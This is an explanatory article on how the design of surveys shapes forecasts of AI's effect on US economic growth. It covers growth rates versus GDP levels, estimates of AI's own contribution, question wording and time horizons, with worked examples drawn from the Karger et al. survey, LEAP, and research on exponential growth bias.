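# How survey design shapes expert forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth

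## What do surveys about AI and economic growth ask?

Economists and forecasting organisations run surveys to learn how fast people expect the economy to grow as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. Depending on the survey, respondents may estimate average growth up to some year, give the chance that growth will pass a threshold, or just say whether they agree that AI will raise growth. The organisers publish a summary of the answers, usually the median.

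One reason to survey people about AI and economic growth is that economists' models give very different results. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Arnon, using a budget model from the Wharton School, projects that AI will make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035. Economists at the OECD think AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade in the countries most exposed to it. Korinek has modelled an economy in which machines outperform most workers and productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. These projections start from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will adopt it, and surveys can collect judgements about both.

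Surveys have asked experts different questions about AI's effects. The Clark Center, which polls a panel of leading US economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade, and most panellists were unsure about the size of the effect. Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform humans at all tasks, a question that does not cover economic growth. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast growth rates.

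The number that comes back depends on what people believe, and also on the question. Someone who expects AI to lift growth a little in the 2020s and a lot in the 2040s will report a small figure for the years to 2030 and a large one for the years to 2050, without having changed her mind. A change in reported answers that comes from how the survey was built, with no difference in belief behind it, is a design effect. (Sampling statisticians use the phrase for something else, the precision lost or gained through the way a sample is drawn.)

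### Output, growth and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. The growth rate is the percentage change in real GDP. If the money value of output rises 5% in a year while prices rise 3%, the growth rate is about 1.9%. The GDP level is the size of real GDP at a given date. A forecaster who expects 2.5% annual growth for ten years could also say that the economy will be 1.28 times its current size, or 5% larger than it would have been with 2% annual growth.

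Growth over several years needs one more step. Annualised growth is the constant yearly rate that would produce the total change. Karger and colleagues explained it to their respondents with US figures: GDP grew 2.5% from 2021 to 2022 and 2.9% from 2022 to 2023, which compounds to 5.47% over the two years, and a steady 2.70% a year would have led to the same place. For the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 the formula is

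$$g = \left(\frac{Y_{2030}}{Y_{2025}}\right)^{1/5} - 1$$

where $Y$ is real GDP at the start of the year. The calculation discards the order of events. Four years at 2% followed by one at 10% come out at an annualised 3.6%, exactly like five uneventful years at 3.6%.

Output can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If output rises 3% and hours rise 1%, labour productivity rises about 2%. Some of that gain may come from extra machinery, so economists also compute total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output a given amount of labour and capital together can produce. Suppose hours stay flat, the stock of machines and buildings grows 3%, and output grows 2%. Labour productivity has then grown 2%. With capital weighted at a third, a conventional share, combined inputs have grown 1%, and the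 remaining 1% is TFP growth. Two forecasters who expect the same economic outcome can therefore give different figures for "productivity" if one means labour productivity and the other means TFP.

### Medians, percentiles and two looser terms

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. For five forecasts of 2%, 2.3%, 2.5%, 3% and 20%, the median is 2.5%, while the average is about 6% because of the one large forecast.

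Percentiles describe a single respondent's uncertainty. If her 10th percentile is 1% and her 90th is 5%, she sees one chance in ten that growth will be below 1% and one chance in ten that it will be above 5%. Her 50th percentile, or median, is the value she thinks growth is equally likely to be above or below. Survey reports also use "median" for the middle answer across respondents. "The median economist expects 2.5%" normally means that researchers took each economist's 50th percentile and the middle one was 2.5%.

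Asking for the outer percentiles as well is worthwhile because respondents are unsure of their own answers and also disagree with each other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe LEAP, a repeated survey of AI experts. They found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts.

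Two terms common in the wider debate, "transformative AI" and "explosive growth", have no settled definition. Transformative AI usually means AI whose effect on society would rival that of the industrial revolution. Writers who want a number sometimes take this to mean a tenfold rise in the growth rate of the world economy, from around 3% a year to around 30%. Explosive growth means growth far above anything in modern history, and a common cut-off is 30% a year or more. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. However, Karger and colleagues, describing a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, define explosive growth only as rates "significantly higher than recent historical trends". Two respondents who expect the same future could therefore give opposite answers to a question about explosive growth, if one uses this looser definition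 and the other has 30% in mind. Karger and colleagues used neither term in their GDP question.

### The economic effects survey

The survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, hereafter the economic effects survey, is useful to examine closely because its organisers published nearly all of the questionnaire. They came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which also runs LEAP. The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and had five groups of respondents.

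| Group | Whom the organisers recruited | Final sample | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Mainly authors of work on AI, growth or technological change | 69 | $100 an hour |
| AI company staff | Researchers and engineers at firms that build or apply leading models | 27 | $100 an hour |
| AI policy researchers | Staff of US think tanks and similar bodies | 25 | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | People with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments | 38 | $60 an hour |
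| General public | Americans on an online recruitment platform | 401 | $30, later $40, in total |

Karger's team call the first group "academic economists" in the abstract, though economists in government and industry also qualified. In most of their analyses, they merge the company staff and policy researchers into a single group of "AI experts". The number of people who declined and the weighting of the economists who accepted matter for interpreting the results, but they concern the sample more than the questionnaire.

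The survey took 8 hours on average. Respondents paid by the hour reported their own hours and could claim between five and ten. The organisers also promised prizes for the best written explanations of forecasts, with $500 for experts and superforecasters and $100 for members of the public. They did not reward accuracy, which would be difficult to do for a question about 2050.

The survey was unusually long because it included so many forecasts. Respondents first predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2030. They then forecast some near-term figures, such as the unemployment rate in March 2026, and many outcomes for 2030 and 2050, including labour productivity, total factor productivity (TFP), the share of people in the labour force, wealth inequality and life satisfaction. The last part covered six policies, from retraining support to a universal basic income.

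On GDP, Karger and colleagues asked for the "annualized change, in percent," in US real GDP over two windows. One runs from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, the other from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. The published charts label the answers "2030" and "2050", but each is an average over the five years before that date, and the first window was already nine months old when the earliest respondents sat down to it. For each window a respondent supplied eight numbers:

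- an unconditional forecast, which takes everything into account and assumes no scenario: 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles
- a forecast assuming slow AI progress: 50th percentile
- a forecast assuming moderate AI progress: 50th percentile
- a forecast assuming rapid AI progress: 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles

"Slow", "moderate" and "rapid" refer to three short descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030. The list contains sixteen forecasts of GDP growth over the two windows, and the policy part required up to 28 more. For these, respondents forecast GDP growth again with none of the six policies in force and with each policy alone, both with and without rapid AI progress.

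The GDP question came with a definition of real GDP, the worked example of annualisation and a chart of past growth. Respondents were also told to enter −100% if they thought the question might become invalid, for instance because human economic activity had ceased. Some did, including one superforecaster and one economist who each saw at least a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe by 2050. Both entered −100% as their 10th percentile and explained why. A few such answers would lower an average sharply but hardly change a median.

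The median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year in both windows without assuming a scenario. Under the rapid scenario, the median was 3.3% for the first window and 3.5% for the second. Karger and colleagues put the typical forecast from government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The last ten-year period in which US growth exceeded 3.5% was 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers.

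These medians come from about 65 economists, because some economists' GDP forecasts failed the organisers' consistency checks. Karger's team resampled the answers to estimate how much each median might have varied with a different sample of similar economists. For the first window, the 95% interval is 2.0% to 2.8% for the unconditional median and 3.0% to 3.9% for the rapid one. The rise from 3.3% to 3.5% between the two windows is well within that sampling error.

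### Telling a design effect from a difference in belief

Nobody observes beliefs directly, so researchers can detect a design effect only by changing the question, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answers change. The comparison is less reliable the more other things differ.

Random assignment is the best way to test whether a question's wording changes the forecasts. The organisers randomly give each respondent one of two wordings. With enough people, the two groups hold much the same beliefs on average, and they answer in the same weeks, so if their medians differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) ran this kind of test on forecasts of three studies in development economics. They randomly varied the size of the reference values, the units, whether respondents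 typed a number or moved a slider, and the slider's range. The forecasts mostly held steady, though wider sliders went with higher forecasts across the distribution. This is mildly reassuring about forecasting surveys in general, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of growth in 2050, where respondents have much less information than they do about an experiment with a written plan.

Even a clean experiment can leave it unclear why two wordings get different answers. The research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do all tasks and others when machines would be able to do all occupations, and the median date for tasks was 69 years earlier. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites this result as a sign of how much wording can bias answers. Connacher Murphy, the first author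 of LEAP's report, replied that one can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. If they are not, the two groups answered different questions, and at least some of the 69-year difference reflects that rather than bias.

The same post cites a 2023 FRI survey on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percent, and 1 in 15 million when they replied in odds and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Murphy attributed the gap to the special difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. That difficulty does not affect a forecast of 3% growth, but it might affect a forecast of the chance of 30% growth.

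Where random assignment is impractical, researchers can put both versions of a question to the same people, which removes the risk that two groups held different views to begin with. Asking the same people twice may understate a design effect, because they remember their first answer. Someone who has just written 2.5% for one version will be reluctant to write 4% for the next, and the organisers may add to that reluctance. In the economic effects survey, Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's forecasts under the scenarios were consistent with the unconditional one, and invited changes where they were not. The method may also overstate a design effect if seeing both versions side by side leads respondents to look for a difference between them.

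Leaving some months between the two versions of a question weakens respondents' memory of the first, but it also gives events time to change their views. In the first wave of LEAP, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Nine months later it asked the panel again, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, even though the people and the question were the same. If the second wave had used new wording, no one could have told how much of the rise was due to the wording.

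LEAP also allows an approximate comparison of how the same people answer different GDP questions. In February 2026, its experts' median forecast for US growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario was 5%. In June and July, the panel forecast growth in advanced economies as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median under the rapid scenario was again 5%. The upper tail rose slightly, with the median 90th percentile going from 8.6% for the US to at least 10% for advanced economies. The experts may think that the US and its peers would grow at the same pace with such AI, or they may have chosen 5% because it is a convenient round number. The published medians don't show which explanation is right, and they don't track the same individuals between surveys.

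Comparisons between surveys provide the weakest evidence. Two surveys almost always differ in who answered, when they answered and how the questions were worded, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Karger and colleagues provide a check on how large this gap can get when the wording barely changes, because LEAP's February 2026 wave was an abridged version of their questionnaire, including the GDP forecasts. For growth in the second window under the rapid scenario, the median forecast across all types of experts was 4.0% in the economic effects survey and 5.0% in LEAP.

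Part of that gap comes from the mix of respondents. Economists make up 57% of the experts in the economic effects survey and 23% in LEAP, and in both surveys they forecast lower growth than the AI experts do. Among economists alone, the median is 3.5% in the economic effects survey and 4.0% in LEAP. The remaining half point could be due to chance, which economists took part, or when they answered, since LEAP's wave opened in February and many of the other answers date from the previous autumn. Effort could also matter, since LEAP's panellists answered a shortened questionnaire and the full one took 8 hours on average. Because two surveys that ask nearly the same thing can differ by half a point to a full point, a gap of that size between surveys with different questions is poor evidence that the questions caused it.

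### Wording tests on AI and GDP

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that all three of LEAP's scenarios assume considerable progress, so even the slow one may pull answers upward. In the discussion below the post, its author added that the organisers can measure such a bias only by asking at least two versions of a question and comparing the answers. Murphy agreed that framing matters, and wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was already testing the effects of framing and of the setting in which people answer, with results to follow. A limited search found no published results from those tests, and no randomised test by anyone else of how to word questions about AI and GDP, though such tests may well exist.

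A convincing test of question wording would need many respondents. Suppose Karger's team had given each half of their economists a different wording of the rapid-scenario question for the first window. Each half's median would have been less certain than the full group's. By a rough calculation from the published interval, the two medians would have had to differ by about 0.9 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is more than the 0.8 points by which assuming rapid AI progress moved the economists' median for that window. The same calculation for the general public, with almost 300 usable answers, gives a threshold of about 0.4 points, but wording may sway people without settled views on growth more than it sways economists.

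## Does it matter whether people forecast a growth rate, a level of GDP or AI's contribution?

Survey organisers can ask how fast GDP will grow, how large it will be at some date, or how much growth AI will add. A respondent's answers to these three questions can be inconsistent, because most people have only a partial view of the future and do the arithmetic roughly. Experiments in psychology and finance give some idea of how large the inconsistencies are, but few of these experiments involved economists and none involved AI.

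### Turning rates into levels

The GDP level at a given date depends on the growth rate of every year before it:

$$Y_{2050} = Y_{2025} \times (1+g_{2025}) \times (1+g_{2026}) \times \dots \times (1+g_{2049})$$

Here each $g$ is growth during a single year. If the growth rate is constant, the number of years the economy takes to double is 70 divided by the rate in percent, a shortcut called the rule of 70 (Mother Jones blog, 2009). At 3.5% the economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

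Karger and colleagues converted the growth forecasts of economists in the economic effects survey into levels of GDP. The economists' unconditional forecasts lead to a real GDP of $43.7 trillion in 2050, and their forecasts under the rapid scenario lead to $54.7 trillion. The growth rates, 2.5% and 3.5%, look close together, but they result in a difference of $11 trillion a year. That makes the economy 25% larger under the rapid scenario, which is about how much larger the US economy is today than it was in 2016.

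Karger's team had not asked the economists about the fifteen years between the survey's two windows, so to calculate the $54.7 trillion it assumed that growth moved in a straight line from the first rate to the second. In the rapid scenario, growth rises gradually from 3.3% to 3.5%. The growth rates for 15 of the 25 years behind the $54.7 trillion therefore come from the team's assumption.

Whether people forecast rates or levels also affects the panel's average. Suppose half of a panel expects 2% growth for 25 years and the other half expects 8%. Their average rate is 5%, which would make the economy 3.4 times its current size after 25 years. If the same people forecast the level of GDP, half say 1.6 times its current size and half say 6.8 times, so the average is 4.2 times. The high forecasts count for more in an average of levels because compounding raises them proportionally more than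 the low ones.

Medians avoid this problem when each respondent gives a single rate, because converting rates to levels keeps the answers in the same order. With two windows, the economist who gives the median forecast for the first may be far from the median for the second, so $54.7 trillion need not be the median of the levels the economists would have given.

### What the rate in a final window leaves out

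The years the survey doesn't ask about can matter a great deal. People forecasting either of the two invented paths for the US economy below would give the same answers to the survey's questions.

| | Steady path | Boom path |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Growth, 2030–2039 | 3.5% | 10% |
| Growth, 2040–2044 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GDP at the start of 2050, as a multiple of 2025 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
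| Answers to the survey | 3.3% and 3.5% | 3.3% and 3.5% |

Americans will produce 84% more in 2050 on the boom path than on the steady path. Yet a respondent who expects the boom path would type the same two numbers as one who expects the steady path, and the results would list both as expecting AI to have a moderate effect.

Ten years of 10% growth is extreme, but a temporary boom is plausible, because a new technology can raise growth while firms adopt it and then leave the economy larger and growing at its old pace. Aghion and Bunel, whose estimates Karger and colleagues review, expect AI's productivity gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. A milder boom of 5% a year in the 2030s would still leave GDP in 2050 about 15% above the steady path. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, so some respondents might well expect a boom in the following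 decade.

A question about the level of GDP in 2050 would separate the two paths, but it too can hide differences between forecasts. Twenty years of growth at 2.5% followed by five at 7.4% would also make the economy 2.3 times its 2025 size. A respondent who expects growth to roughly triple by the late 2040s would therefore forecast the same level as someone who expects the steady path. Organisers need to ask for both the level and the growth rate if they want to know how much AI will have changed the economy by 2050 and how fast it will be growing then.

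### Whether people can do the conversion

Survey organisers can't reliably work out a respondent's forecast of a total from their forecast of a growth rate over the same years, or the reverse, because most people make mistakes converting between the two. Psychologists have known this for half a century. In the best-known experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend rapidly rising series of numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) includes a series of this kind, an invented index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, and the correct value five years later is 22,026.

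Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the pattern in people's answers to such problems. If the true series grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ at each step, people extend it by a factor of $\alpha e^{\beta b}$, where $\alpha$ is 1 or slightly more and $\beta$ is usually below 0.2. They understand that the series multiplies, but they usually apply less than a fifth of the true exponent. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.2, someone extending the index above would multiply it by 1.2 a year and reach about 400. Going year by year didn't help, because people used the same low multiplier at every step.

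More data didn't help either. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same curves, represented by three, five or seven numbers. The answers from students who saw seven numbers were about a third as high as those from students who saw three.

These results say little about how badly anyone would misjudge GDP. The students had 20 seconds per problem, and no economy multiplies by 2.7 in a year. At ordinary growth rates the curve is nearly straight for a while, so a person who ignores compounding altogether and just multiplies the rate by the number of years doesn't go far wrong:

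| Growth per year | Total growth over 5 years: multiplied | compounded | Total growth over 25 years: multiplied | compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 62.5% | 85% |
| 3.5% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 87.5% | 136% |
| 10% | 50% | 61% | 250% | 983% |
| 30% | 150% | 271% | 750% | about 70,500% |

The error is trivial for 2.5% annual growth over five years and enormous for 30% annual growth over 25 years. A question about the level of GDP in 2050 would therefore work worst for respondents who expect explosive growth.

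*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) studied a problem closer to the one growth forecasters face, in four experiments with laypeople and experts. In one problem, participants estimated how much an economy would grow in total over 25 years at 5% a year. The answer is 238.64%, and about nine in ten guessed too low. Only 10–15% gave an answer between half the true value and double it.

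Ignoring compounding and multiplying 25 by 5 gives 125%, which lies inside that generous range. The published percentages therefore imply that nearly three-quarters of participants gave an answer lower than 125%. *How Economic Laypeople Perceive Economic Growth and Inflation* (Christandl, 2008), a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, attributes the low guesses to various unsuitable methods of calculation. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference, and presenting the problem as a financial investment helped slightly. Numerate people can also guess too high. The Mother Jones blogger reckoned that 5% growth would double the economy in about 12 years and so quadruple it in 25, an increase of 300%.

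Bryan Caplan, an economist who has long argued that the public is too pessimistic about the economy, took the experiments as support for his view. But in *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* on Bet On It, he also asked whether people would have made the same mistake about the growth of algae. If so, the problem is arithmetic rather than pessimism. That would be more worrying for survey designers, because two respondents with identical beliefs about the economy could then forecast very different levels of GDP.

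Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines when judging them by intuition. They measured it using American households' answers to questions about loan interest in 1977 and 1983. More biased households borrowed more and saved less, and the measure didn't seem to be just a stand-in for general financial sophistication. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for correct answers and classed about a third of them as fully biased. A simple graph did not improve their answers.

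The bias probably makes forecasts higher when a survey asks for a growth rate than when it asks for a level of GDP, whether respondents think in rates or in levels. A respondent who expects 5% annual growth but ignores compounding would say the economy will be 125% larger in 25 years, which corresponds to 3.3% a year. One who expects the economy to be 239% larger by then, and makes the same mistake, would divide by 25 and give a yearly rate of about 9.5%, when the correct rate is 5%.

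Economists should be much less prone to this. The experts in Christandl and Fetchenhauer's experiments still underestimated growth, but by less than the laypeople did. The economic effects survey gave respondents hours to work and a worked example of annualisation, and most economists already think about growth as a yearly rate, so they had nothing to convert. The other groups may still be prone to it. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overrate their ability to solve compounding problems, even with a spreadsheet, so respondents who need to check their calculations may not do so.

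Expressing a growth rate as a doubling time can make people less likely to underestimate growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how far an epidemic would spread. When the question said cases grew 9% a day, 65% of respondents underestimated the total, compared with 41% when it described nearly the same growth as a doubling every eight days. For growth of 26% a day, or a doubling every three days, the shares were 90% and 67%. A survey of the public could show, next to the box for the growth rate, how long the economy would take to double at the rate entered.

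### Prices, returns and ten-year totals

Finance researchers have compared rate and level questions more directly, because forecasters can predict either a share's future price or its return (the percentage change in price). In *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005) gave about 250 students at two German universities the past prices of seven stock market series. Half forecast prices and half forecast returns. Students who forecast returns expected larger gains on rising series and larger losses on falling series than students who forecast prices, so forecasting returns seems to have led them to extend the trend further. The students who forecast returns also gave narrower uncertainty ranges. Both differences were smaller among students with more financial education.

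GDP nearly always rises, so this result suggests that questions about growth rates would produce higher forecasts than questions about levels. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016) tested the idea more carefully in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* by varying the question and the chart separately. In their first experiment, 179 students saw artificial share histories, drawn either as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns, and forecast the next month. Asking for a return instead of a price raised expectations by 2.4 percentage points a month, while showing past returns instead of past prices lowered them by 1.7 points. In a second experiment, with 169 students who were paid for accuracy, the corresponding effects were 1.9 and 1.0 points. This time the effects did not clearly depend on whether the series had been rising or falling.

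The third experiment matters most here because its 212 participants were finance professionals with an average of 23 years in the industry. Over 12 rounds between 2012 and 2015, some forecast the level of the DAX, the main German share index, one month ahead, and the others forecast its return. Although participants had all their usual sources of information, the return group's forecasts were higher by 1.1 percentage points a month. For forecasts a year ahead, the difference was 1.8 percentage points, but it could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.079).

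Exponential growth bias can't account for these gaps, since there is nothing to compound within a single month. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber attribute them to intuitive thinking. In the two student experiments, people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers showed smaller gaps. The gaps also came mainly when the chart and the question used different formats. The economic effects survey paired a chart of past growth with a question about future growth, so its formats matched.

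Economists forecasting GDP may also be subject to this effect, since expertise only partly protected the professionals. The effect would probably be smaller, though. In the German data that the researchers used to build their artificial shares, monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 6%, so an effect of 1.1 points is small beside the usual swings. GDP growth varies far less, and an economist who entered a growth rate a point higher than she meant would probably notice.

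In *Measuring Long-Run Expectations that Correlate with Investment Decisions*, Haan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 3,060 American adults to forecast the change in the S&P 500 share index over the next ten years, which is nearer to the horizon of AI growth surveys. They randomly assigned each person to give either the average yearly change or the total change. The first group's average forecast was 5.3% a year, which would produce a total of 68% over ten years. The second group's average forecast was a total of 16%, and the mean was only 1.4% a year when the researchers annualised each person's total.

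Here too, compounding explains little of the gap. Even without it, ten years at 5.3% add up to 53%, more than three times the total that people gave. Education and financial knowledge didn't close the gap either. Respondents with full marks on a financial literacy quiz averaged 5.8% a year when asked for an annual rate and the equivalent of 1.8% a year when asked for the total, a gap about as large as everyone else's. Some people may have answered the question about the ten-year total with a number that would be reasonable for a year or two.

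Haan and colleagues favor asking about the total return because those forecasts better predicted how people invested, although forecasts of the yearly average were closer to what shares have returned in the past. Before forecasting, each participant divided $50,000 between shares and a safe bond, with a small payment depending on the result. Participants whose forecasts were one standard deviation higher had put 7.5 percentage points more into shares if they forecast the total, and 4.3 points more if they forecast the yearly average. Among the most financially literate, the two forecasts predicted choices about equally well. Shiller and Thompson, who found a similar gap between the two kinds of forecast in surveys of home buyers, instead dropped their questions about total growth.

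This experiment is the most relevant of these to the public's answers in the economic effects survey. Under the rapid scenario, the median member of the public forecast growth of 4.5% a year for 2045–2049. A question about total growth might have drawn answers equivalent to a much lower rate, and it isn't clear which answer would have been closer to what people believed. Haan and colleagues point out that professional surveys nearly always ask for yearly averages, so there is less evidence about how economists would answer a question about total growth.

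### AI's own contribution

Organisers can also ask how much growth AI will add. Many readers want this number, and it excludes the effects of wars, birth rates and everything else that moves GDP. But to answer, respondents have to estimate how fast the economy would grow without AI. Two economists who both forecast 2.5% growth can therefore give very different answers. If one thinks growth would have been 1.7% without AI, she will put AI's contribution at 0.8 percentage points. If the other thinks it would have been 2.3%, he will put the contribution at 0.2 points.

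Respondents asked for AI's contribution may also have different comparisons in mind. "Without AI" could mean a world in which nobody had invented it, or one in which AI stays as capable as it is today. Companies that now spend heavily on data centres would have spent some of that money on other things, and a careful respondent would have to guess what.

In the economic effects survey, the AI effect implied by productivity forecasts depends heavily on the baseline. The median economist expected TFP to grow 1.2% a year in the first window and 1.5% in the second. Karger and colleagues compare these figures with the recent rate of 0.97%, which suggests that AI adds 0.2 percentage points at first and 0.5 points later. They also report Congressional Budget Office forecasts of 0.82% for the late 2020s and 1.1% for the late 2040s. Compared with those, the addition is 0.4 points in both windows. The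 same answers therefore imply either that AI's effect more than doubles or that it stays flat. Both baselines may already include some of AI's effect.

Published estimates of AI's contribution differ in their units as well as their baselines. Besides the Wharton and OECD figures, Karger and colleagues cite three estimates of what AI will add to TFP growth: about 0.07 percentage points a year from Acemoglu, 0.25–0.6 from Filippucci, Gal and Schief, and 0.5–1.3 from Aghion and Bunel. The table puts all five on a common scale, on the assumption that each yearly addition lasts ten years and the Wharton gain builds up evenly from 2025.

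| Estimate | What it measures | Added growth per year | Gain in level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Arnon (Wharton) | GDP | 0.15 points | 1.5% |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | TFP | 0.25–0.6 points | 2.5–6% |
| OECD | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 points | 4–14% |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.5–1.3 points | 5–14% |

On a common scale, Wharton's 1.5% is about a ninth as large as the OECD's upper figure of 1.3 points, though a reader who saw only the published numbers could easily think it was the bigger effect.

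Even after conversion, the rows measure slightly different things. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable and firms buy more equipment, which further raises output per worker. In the standard growth model, with capital weighted at a third, each point of TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by 1.5 points. The range from Filippucci, Gal and Schief would then be roughly 0.4–0.9 points, well inside the OECD's.

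It also matters how long AI's addition to growth lasts. An extra half a point a year for ten years leaves GDP permanently 5% higher than it would have been, and 25 years of the same addition leaves it 13% higher. In Arnon's projection, the boost to growth fades, with GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. If a survey asked how many points AI will add to growth without giving dates, the average answer would combine forecasts of short-lived and long-lasting boosts.

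Economists have answered questions about AI's contribution, but in words rather than numbers. The Economics Observatory lists ten statements put to expert economists and the public, who answer on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. One is that the use of AI over the next ten years will substantially raise the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe. The 2025 Clark Center poll that Karger and colleagues mention is of the same type. Such questions are specifically about AI's effect, unlike a GDP forecast, but they don't define "substantially". An economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point a year to growth could reasonably agree or disagree.

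Panellists' comments can show what they are comparing AI with. In an undated Kent Clark Center poll, Nicholas Bloom of Stanford doubted that AI would have a large effect because growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many remarkable inventions, and because ten years is too short for any big invention to change GDP. His baseline seems to be a trend that already includes a steady flow of new technology. On that view, AI may keep growth from falling, and a question about whether growth will increase would not capture that contribution.

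A limited search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks for AI's contribution to growth as a number. The economic effects survey comes closest, because its forecasts for the rapid scenario can be compared with its unconditional forecasts. Economists' median growth forecasts for the first window differ by 0.8 percentage points, and the 25% gap in GDP by 2050 is equivalent to about 0.9 points of growth a year. Because the unconditional forecasts already include the AI progress that respondents expect, these gaps measure only what rapid progress would add to them.

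Karger's team faced the same problem when they estimated job losses from AI. They assumed that AI displaces hardly anyone in the slow scenario, even though AI in that scenario can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. They then attributed the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts to AI, but warned that worlds with slow and rapid progress probably differ in other ways, so the difference doesn't isolate AI's effect.

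The policy part of the survey suggests a better method. Each respondent made a forecast without any of the policies and a forecast with one, so the organisers could subtract the first from the second to get the policy's expected effect. A survey could do the same for AI by asking for one forecast in which AI's capabilities stay at their 2025 level and another that takes everything into account. Respondents would still have to imagine an economy in which AI had stopped improving, but they would all be imagining the same scenario.

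### Output per person and per worker

GDP also grows when the population does, which doesn't make the average person richer and complicates comparisons with the past. Karger and colleagues note that US growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, above the 3.5% that economists forecast for the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. But the population was growing much faster in the earlier period. If it grew about 1.5% a year then and grows 0.3% a year in the late 2040s, output per person rose about 2.5% a year in the earlier period and would rise 3.2% in the rapid scenario. A respondent who thinks AI will bring the fastest rise in living standards in modern American history could therefore forecast slower GDP growth than in the 1950s and 1960s.

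GDP forecasts can understate AI's effect on productivity even more if the workforce shrinks. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 58.3% in the unconditional forecast. With the same adult population, the labour force would be about 6% smaller. GDP would be 25% larger, so output per member of the labour force would be about 33% larger. Survey organisers would therefore find a stronger effect of AI if they asked about productivity than if they asked about GDP, even if respondents' beliefs were the same. If AI led many more people to stop working, the difference would be larger still, and GDP could grow modestly while each remaining worker produced several times as much.

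Because the economists forecast GDP, TFP and participation separately, one can check whether their answers are consistent. Their median forecast for TFP growth in the second window under the rapid scenario is 2.5%. In the standard growth model, that supports growth in output per worker of about 3.75%. Their forecasts of GDP and participation imply about 3.6%, if the adult population grows 0.3% a year. For the unconditional forecasts, the two figures are about 2.25% and 2.4%. The medians come from slightly different sets of people and the population figure is a guess, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that economists, as a group, forecast output and productivity consistently when both questions ask for yearly rates.

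## How does the time horizon change the answers?

Organisers who ask for a yearly growth rate still have to choose which years to ask about. They can ask for average growth over a fixed window, such as 2045–2049, or for growth in a single year, or they can ask whether growth will pass a certain threshold in any year before a deadline. The same forecaster can give very different numbers to these questions, and her answers may also change with how far away the window is.

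### Windows, named years and deadlines

Imagine a forecaster who expects the US economy to grow 2.5% in a normal year. She also sees a 1% chance of 30% growth in each year from 2025 to 2049, whatever happened the year before. Her answers would be:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Average growth in 2045–2049 (median) | 2.5% |
| Chance that growth averages at least 30% in 2045–2049 | 1 in 10 billion |
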